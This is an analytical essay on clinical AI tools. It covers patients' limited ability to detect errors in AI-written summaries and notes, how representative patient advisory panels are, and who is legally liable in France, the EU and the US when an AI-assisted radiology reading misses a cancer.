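Patients may find it harder to check summaries of test results, partly because AI makes them so easy to read. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) gave 314 patients in Milan radiologists' reports paired with versions that ChatGPT-4 had shortened to 50 words. Patients didn't know which was which, and preferred the AI version in 63% of comparisons. Twenty physicians judged the AI versions potentially misleading in 10.5% of ratings and less than "correct" in 28%, though they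 found no major clinical errors. Magni and colleagues didn't ask patients about correctness, and the patients would have struggled to judge it because the reports were about other people.

Patients can also feel that they understand a summary without knowing whether it's right. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* found that patients were confident that they understood the original report in 26% of responses and the AI summary in 98%. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings very or extremely well, so some patients were probably confident that they understood summaries that the radiologists rated lower. A clear but wrong summary may not prompt a patient to ask her doctor what it means, as a confusing report would.

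An earlier study of medical advice, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), found similar results. Participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. The models are now out of date, but a newer model's more fluent writing wouldn't help readers spot its remaining mistakes.

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study of how members of the public use medical advice from language models. According to a revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, either with one of three language models or in a control group. The models performed strongly on their own, but people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing an appropriate level of care and worse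 at identifying the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found that users and models gave each other incomplete information and that users had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

These results make it hard to rely on patients to judge an AI diagnosis. To use a model's suggestions well, a person has to recognise which one fits the case, and checking a diagnosis takes the same ability. Doctors had a similar problem in Goh's trial, where those with access to GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. The study is limited as evidence about patients because its participants worked on invented cases, so they lacked a real patient's best advantage, which is knowing her own history. It also compared people with and without a model, and did not measure how often they rejected wrong advice. Newer models may be better at asking for details that a user has left out, which would improve the advice but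 not the user's ability to judge it.

### From noticing a mistake to correcting it

A patient who finds a mistake still has to tell someone, and many don't. In a national Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of the people who had found an error or omission in their record did nothing about it. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* mentions one possible reason, that patients may fear being seen as difficult if they dispute a note. Patients who do report mistakes can also have trouble getting them corrected. In Bell's survey, one said that correcting a record had taken months, and another never heard back from the clinic.

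Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 mistakes that patients could recognise, and doctors correct 60 of them. If half of the patients read their notes, and those readers recognise half of the remaining mistakes they see, they will notice ten. If 42% of them then do nothing, the clinic will hear about roughly six of the 40 mistakes its doctors missed. Only the 42%, which is the Swedish figure, is not a guess. Still, the calculation suggests that a clinic could gain as much by getting more patients to read their notes, or by making mistakes easier to report, as by teaching patients to read more carefully.

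Six reports could still be valuable if someone reads them together. If three patients reported the same garbled drug name, that would suggest a fault in the scribe, and the clinic could then check other patients' notes for it. But this takes staff time. *The Patient Voice Is In*, an article on using patients' reports to improve diagnosis, predicts that AI will make such reports easier to collect and analyse, but warns that organisations have limited capacity to act on them.

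Reporting harm from the retina program would be harder than correcting a note. The patient must know that the clinic used the program, which is one practical reason for the duty to inform her. She must also connect the program with what happened to her. If it wrongly clears her eye in March and another hospital finds advanced disease in November, the clinic may never learn of the mistake unless she or the hospital reports it. Her report would give the panel an all-clear that later proved wrong, which few of its records contain. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients' ability to act should be treated as a potential safety mechanism throughout their care, and that patients should be able to find out what AI is doing, contest its role and reach a person who can intervene. These are sensible conditions for useful reports, but the argument needs evidence that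 such reports prevent harm.

### Deciding which errors matter most

Patients can say which errors they most want to avoid even if they can't detect them. Suppose one setting of the retina program misses 13 of every 100 diseased eyes and sends 9 of every 100 healthy people to a specialist, while a more cautious setting misses 5 and sends 25. Patients who understood those figures could choose between the settings without seeing a photograph. Their choice would make the program legitimate and also set the miss rate at which testers should fail it.

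Developers and hospitals seldom seem to ask patients to make this kind of decision. For the Toronto kidney model, clinicians rather than families chose the sensitivity target. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, offer a guide for a doctor and patient to discuss the patient's values and then decide whether to use AI. They had not yet tested it. The guide also covers one patient at a time, and by then the developer or hospital has probably already chosen the program's settings. *Black box no more*, a review of guidance on buying medical-imaging AI, criticizes many developers for asking for users' feedback only afterwards, when changes can be expensive.

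Some studies involve patients early. *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool*, a British study of software that assesses lung nodules, had one patient representative on its management group, who contributed from the start, and another on its steering committee. The researchers also held workshops with people who had lung nodules, cancer or neither. Participants commented on health inequalities, recruitment and the design of the data collection. A patient on such a committee could reasonably ask what miss rate would count as failure.

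Patients would need some preparation for that conversation. One member of the public in Rainey's study thought people should hear that a tool had read 10,000 MRI scans without a mistake, or that it was right 99.999% of the time. By that standard, a clinic would have to reject LumineticsCore, even if most of the clinic's patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. Patients need to see the tool's results alongside those of the alternatives, including doing nothing.

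### Who takes part

Researchers often consult patients other than those a tool is most likely to fail. Of the people in Richardson's focus groups, 93% were white and 45% had worked in health care or health science. Among the council members who took Stein's survey, 95% were white and 81% had at least a bachelor's degree. These councils are probably the closest equivalent to the patient seats on a human-warranty panel, because they advise hospitals year-round and a hospital could easily recruit from them, but members rated their understanding of how AI models work at 3 out of 5.

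Recruitment and lack of pay explain some of this. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on online workshops for a European project developing AI tools for Parkinson's disease. The eleven patients were recruited through the contacts of a project member who has the disease. They had to speak English and have a basic understanding of AI, and they were not paid for the two-hour session. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured people with a strong interest in AI. Rainey and colleagues recruited through social media, required fluent English and offered no incentive. Their seven members of the public included a retired doctor and a retired computer scientist.

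These choices are understandable in small studies that need people who can discuss an unfamiliar subject, but they would be a serious weakness in a panel that claimed to speak for all of a clinic's patients. In Rabotin's (2026) simulated consultations in Spanish and English, AI scribes carried deliberate interpreter errors into the notes. A patient who needs an interpreter is therefore exposed to an extra source of error, and she may be unable to read the English note well enough to catch it. A panel of fluent English speakers might never think to ask how well the scribe works with interpreters.

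Bell's survey shows a similar gap. After adjustment for other differences, people with no more than a high-school education were 43% less likely than college graduates to report a serious mistake in their notes. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to do so than English speakers. The survey included only 75 people who mainly spoke Spanish, too few for a reliable comparison. The groups that reported serious mistakes less often probably had more trouble finding or reporting them, though their notes may have contained fewer. A hospital that used patients' complaints to decide which AI tools to investigate could conclude that a tool works well for the people who find it hardest to complain.

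On the other hand, sicker patients were almost twice as likely as healthier ones to report a serious mistake, so some of those with most at stake do take part. The dementia interviews also show that researchers can include people whom a demanding online workshop would probably leave out. The eye clinic might make its panel easier to join by paying members, providing an interpreter and inviting carers. An hour of practice with old cases might also help members learn which parts of a record they can judge. Two patients still couldn't represent everyone who uses the clinic, so the panel would need to look separately at the records of groups with no member present.

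### Whether patients have changed a tool

Documented cases of patients' comments changing how a clinical AI tool works are hard to find. Such changes may go unpublished, especially inside companies. The Parkinson's project plans to use its workshops to shape later prototypes, but the 2025 article covers only the first round.

The clearest published changes from patient involvement are to what patients read about AI. For the trial in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, three advisers who had been patients reviewed the information that people would receive around the time of an operation. They helped remove technical and promotional wording and make it clearer that professionals remained responsible. The advisers had no authority over the trial's design or its choice of outcomes, and they were not evaluating an AI tool. Better information helps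 patients, particularly those who need to know what to question. To show that patients improve the tools themselves, a panel would have to record what its patient members objected to, what the maker changed in response, and whether the tool then made fewer of those errors.

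## Who answers when a reviewed tool harms a patient

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to help read chest scans. In March the tool reports nothing suspicious on a woman's scan, and the radiologist agrees. The following January another hospital diagnoses her with lung cancer, and its doctors can see a small shadow in the same place on the March scan. The first hospital's human-warranty panel had reviewed thirty of the tool's cases the previous autumn and found no fault.

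When a reviewed tool harms a patient, each party can shift responsibility to another. The maker can say that a doctor was supposed to check the result. The radiologist can say that the hospital chose the tool, and the hospital can say that its panel had reviewed it. The panel can say that thirty cases could never have revealed every fault. The three views of clinical AI differ on whether human review makes someone properly answerable for the harm or mainly supplies someone to blame.

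### What the radiologist and the hospital owe

Under article L. 1142-1 of the French public health code, health professionals and hospitals must compensate patients for harm from diagnosis or care only if they were at fault, with an exception for defective health products. Cécile Théard-Jallu, a lawyer interviewed by Le Quotidien du Médecin, said that the bioethics law's article on AI contains no sanction of its own and that ordinary medical liability applies. She also reassured doctors that nobody is asking them to verify that an AI tool is reliable. But under the official guide, the radiologist is supposed to validate each decision, so she still has to answer for her reading of the scan.

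Missing a cancer is not automatically a fault, so a court would normally appoint an expert to consider whether a careful radiologist would have seen the shadow in March. The patient will probably lose if most would have missed it. Otherwise, the radiologist can't excuse herself by saying that the tool missed it too. Even a patient who wins may be compensated for only part of her loss, because French courts treat a delayed diagnosis as a lost chance. If the delay took away a 30% chance of avoiding the harm, she receives 30% of the compensation for that harm.

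Who pays depends on where the radiologist works. A public hospital pays for the ordinary faults of its staff, while a radiologist in private practice pays for her own through her insurance. Public hospitals can also owe compensation without fault when equipment they use fails. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this French rule in 2011, in a case about a heated mattress that burned a patient during surgery. If a court treated the AI tool as defective equipment, a patient at a public hospital would not have to prove that anyone there had been careless.

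The hospital may also have made its own mistakes, such as buying the tool without testing it or giving the radiologist too many scans to read properly. The WHO guidance that the ITU reissued suggests treating choosing an AI tool like hiring a doctor. American hospitals can be liable for "negligent credentialing" if they fail to check a doctor's record, and they could have a similar duty to check a tool's record. But the patient would struggle to prove such a failure because the hospital holds most of the evidence.

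In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped injured patients bring claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's wrong output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Actu-Juridique's *La nouvelle directive sur les produits défectueux* attributes this to a lack of political agreement and lobbying by large technology companies. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025. National law therefore still governs claims that a hospital or doctor was at fault.

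### What the maker owes

The patient has a different kind of claim against the maker. Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the French civil code make producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, as Kowalski (2026) explains in a report for the Paris Bar. These articles implement a 1985 EU directive that did not mention software. Many jurisdictions have hesitated to apply product liability to health-care software, according to the ITU text.

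The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes that doubt. It covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

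Most countries were late in preparing for Directive 2024/2853. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished transposing it: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. France had a working group and was consulting interested parties, but had published no draft. In *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, the deputy Sacha Houlié had asked the justice minister in December 2025 when Parliament would see a bill. If France misses the deadline, a patient can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but French judges would have to interpret the existing code in line with it as far as they can.

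The date the tool went on sale matters more than the date of her scan. A tool first sold in 2025 stays under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says a substantial modification or update after the new rules take effect may bring it under them. Two patients scanned at the same hospital on the same day could therefore have different rights if different tools read their scans.

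Strict liability still requires a defect, and one missed cancer doesn't prove that the tool was defective. If the tool finds 90% of cancers, as its maker claimed, this woman may be among the 10% it was expected to miss. She would have a stronger case if the tool missed far more than that, or if it did badly on scans from the hospital's type of scanner. Only the maker and the hospital are likely to have those figures.

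The revised directive is most useful to the patient at this point. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court can presume a defect. Houlié notes a further presumption for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the patient can show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can still try to rebut these presumptions by proving that the tool worked properly. Countries may also apply them differently. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding test of difficulty, which could conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

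Under the directive, the maker also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if it came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Liability is less clear if the tool got worse because the hospital bought a new scanner. Courts must consider how a product can foreseeably interact with other products, so the outcome may depend largely on whether the maker should have expected that scanner and warned the hospital about it.

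The radiologist's agreement with a defective tool doesn't reduce what its maker owes the patient. Under the French civil code, a producer remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else contributed to the harm, though it can later ask that person to pay a share. In principle, the patient can therefore recover damages from the maker before anyone decides how much of the blame belongs to the radiologist.

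### The same case in America

An American patient would have to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. Each side would hire its own medical experts, and a jury would usually decide between them. The maker would have a defence that French product law doesn't offer, the "learned intermediary" doctrine. A company that adequately warned the doctor about a product's risks may avoid liability to the patient, because the doctor's decision breaks the chain of causation. The ITU text suggests that this doctrine could protect AI developers. If it did, the radiologist's check would move legal responsibility away from the maker.

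American courts have begun to handle lawsuits over clinical AI, but two rulings from 2026 concerned documents. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, a Texas appeals court on 21 September refused a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted passages. Acclarent makes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, and added AI features to it in 2021. Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued. One alleges that the system gave the surgeon inaccurate information about where the instruments were. Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

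On 9 March, a federal court in Minnesota had ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about nH Predict, an algorithm that the plaintiffs say the company used to stop paying for care. Neither ruling decided who was at fault, but what a company knew about its tool and how it tested the tool may now become evidence, so a court could look beyond the last person who used it.

### The moral crumple zone

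In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes. She argues that an account of the crash is incomplete if it covers only those mistakes, because the system was designed so that pilots got little practice and then had to take over at the worst moment.

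The radiologist in the cancer case is in a similar position. She didn't train the tool, set its threshold or decide how many scans she would read that day, and she may have had no say in whether to use it. The ITU text warns that if doctors alone answer for AI errors, they could become "scapegoats" for faults they couldn't control. But it also argues against excusing them completely, because a doctor who bears no responsibility has less reason to question the tool.

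She had the scan in front of her, and it is fair to hold her responsible for what a careful radiologist in her position would have seen. But that position is hard to define. A court's expert looks at the March scan knowing that the patient has cancer, and perhaps without first seeing the tool's reassuring result. Experiments have found that even experienced readers often follow wrong AI advice, so the expert may set a standard that few radiologists could meet in practice. A fairer test would give several radiologists the scan with the tool's original output, mixed in with other scans, and count how many noticed the shadow.

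### How mock jurors judge doctors

Researchers have tested part of Elish's idea by asking members of the public to judge invented lawsuits. In a study published in NEJM AI in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the case, one of which didn't mention AI. The other four differed in whether the AI had also missed the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

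Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found what she missed. AZmed, which sells such software, quotes one result in its post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* in which 72.9% sided against a radiologist whom the AI had contradicted. Participants were more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake. In the lung-cancer case, the radiologist and the tool were both wrong, so the tool could reduce the blame she receives, contrary to what the crumple-zone argument suggests.

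Radiologists are most exposed to liability when they overrule a warning and turn out to be wrong. This could apply to some of the German radiologists who rejected their software's safety-net alerts. If radiologists fear being sued over such cases, they may recall every woman the software flags, which would protect them but lead to many needless tests. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged less harshly when told the AI's error rates. A hospital that has measured how often its tool's warnings are wrong can therefore give its radiologists a better defence.

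A later study used the same kind of case to compare a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's feedback with one who read it both before and after. Participants were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. Discussing this result with AJMC (2026), Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, acknowledged that a second reading takes longer and said that each practice must decide whether the protection is worth the time. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also describes the research.

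Other experiments concern treatment. Legal scholars had predicted that American law would punish doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Germans as well in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants in the later study read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

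| What the doctor did | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all three groups, a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors got about the same rating whether they accepted or rejected the advice. The German doctors are the most relevant group for France, because civil courts in both countries rely on experts instead of juries. But the study included only 248 of them, from four academic hospitals, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the Americans they had recruited, under rules set in advance. The ratings also differed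 only modestly, by about 0.7 points or less, and every average was on the favourable side of the scale.

These experiments can't show whether blame moves from the maker to the doctor, because participants judged only the doctor. To test Elish's claim, researchers would have to let participants divide responsibility among the maker, the hospital and the radiologist, then see whether the radiologist's share rises when the story says she was "supervising" the tool. They could add a version in which a panel had approved the tool. Radiologists disagree about who should answer. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

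### Why patients may want a named person

A patient who has lost ten months of treatment may not know which version of the tool read her scan, but she can find out who signed the report. With that name, she can start a claim and demand an explanation. If the hospital has to pay for that person's mistakes, it has a reason to buy safer tools and give its radiologists enough time.

Two recent American cases show how much this can matter, although neither report mentions AI. A jury in Portland, Oregon, awarded $7.8 million to the family of a woman whose radiologist had missed a suspicious mass two years in a row. Her husband wanted a public finding of fault as well as money. He had turned down settlement offers that required him to stay silent and accept that the medical providers were not at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed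 a cancerous mass*.

But he was also a psychiatrist who had noticed the errors himself, and the family's lawyers called the verdict rare because most families lack that expertise. When redress depends on proving fault, only patients who can find the evidence get it. An AI tool makes that evidence harder to find because, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, the tool's opacity can obscure what caused an error.

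In the other case, a radiologist told a woman her scans showed nothing concerning. A Florida hospital argued that it wasn't responsible for him because he worked for an independent group. The parties settled for $7 million, with the hospital paying $5 million and the radiology group $2 million (NDTV, *She Was Told Her Mammogram Was 'Clear'*). The hospital also agreed to advise patients to follow up with their doctors even when their scans look normal. So a claim can change how an institution works, at least when the institution has to pay.

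The incentive is much weaker if only the radiologist pays, since she can't retrain the software or choose another supplier. Naming only the last person in the process is therefore a poor substitute for naming the people who made the earlier decisions. *Implications juridiques et éthiques des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle* (Besse, Besse-Patin and Castets-Renard, 2021) recommends identifying who is responsible for each stage, from collecting the data and training the algorithm to certifying and using it. The hospital could name whoever approved the purchase and whoever monitors the tool, as well as the radiologist.

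### Responsibility without fault

In the same section of its guidance as human warranty, the WHO also suggests what it calls collective responsibility. It worries that when many people share responsibility, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". Everyone involved in developing and deploying a tool would therefore be responsible for the harm, whatever they had intended and however little control they had, and the patient wouldn't have to work out who made the decisive mistake.

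This would make her claim simpler, but the WHO doesn't say how those responsible should divide the cost. If a hospital that tested the tool carefully owes as much as one that never tested it, hospitals have less reason to test. The WHO also wants investigators to identify the relative roles of makers and clinical users, which matters little if everyone is equally responsible. Both aims can be met if the patient is paid first and the makers and hospitals settle their shares afterwards. The revised EU directive partly works this way, but only for defective products.

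Taken literally, collective responsibility could also cover the patients on a panel. Few people would volunteer to read scans they can't interpret if they might have to pay damages when the tool missed a cancer. The WHO probably didn't intend to make patients liable, but any law based on its idea would need to exempt them.

The WHO wants redress to include compensation, rehabilitation, restitution, sanctions where necessary and a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. In the cancer case, compensation could cover lost income and rehabilitation could include support during treatment, but nobody can restore the ten months. To seriously try to prevent a repeat, the maker would have to investigate the error and the hospital would have to check other patients' scans for similar shadows, which could matter more to those patients than anything a court awards.

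The ITU text describes funds that compensate patients without assigning fault. Developers might have to buy insurance or contribute to a fund, and a second fund could compensate patients the insurance didn't cover. In New Zealand, patients with medical injuries receive government-funded compensation and give up the right to sue, except in rare cases of reckless conduct. The WHO said only that it should examine whether such funds suit AI injuries. France has a national fund for some serious medical accidents in which no one was at fault, but it is poorly suited to cases of missed cancer, because most of the harm comes from the disease rather than the care. A fund can also pay a patient without anyone learning why the tool failed, so it would need a separate duty to investigate.

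### Whether a panel's approval is a defence

Under the French civil code, a producer can be liable for a defect even if the product followed existing standards and had official authorisation, so the hospital panel's approval would not excuse the maker either. The maker could still offer the panel's findings as evidence that the tool worked well, but thirty correct results would prove little.

Under the American doctrine of pre-emption, a federal agency's approval of a device may block some claims against its maker. The ITU text expresses doubt that pre-emption should apply if the agency's review was abbreviated or the algorithm has changed since. A hospital panel isn't a federal agency, so its approval would not have this effect.

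The hospital has more to gain, because in a dispute about fault it could use the panel's work to show that it had taken reasonable care. This evidence would be especially useful if the panel had chosen cases sensibly, checked them against later diagnoses and acted on what it found. It would be much less persuasive if the panel had read thirty files without recording how they were chosen. If the panel's minutes showed that a member had raised concerns about small shadows and nobody had replied, the hospital could be worse off than if it had no panel.

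That risk could lead a hospital to keep its minutes vague. Many American states protect doctors' peer-review records from use in lawsuits so that reviewers can speak frankly. A similar rule might make human-warranty panels more frank, but it would also hide evidence from the patient. One compromise would be to protect what individual members said while disclosing how many cases the panel reviewed, what errors it found and what the hospital did in response.

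In its paragraph on human warranty, the WHO doesn't say what panel members owe a patient if they were wrong. They didn't treat her and probably never saw her scan, so it would be hard to show that they caused her harm, and it seems fairer for the hospital that appointed them to answer for their work. They should still reopen the review when they learn of her cancer. They could check whether any of the thirty cases involved a similar shadow, ask the maker about other missed cancers, and tell the patient what they examined before the hospital relied on their approval.
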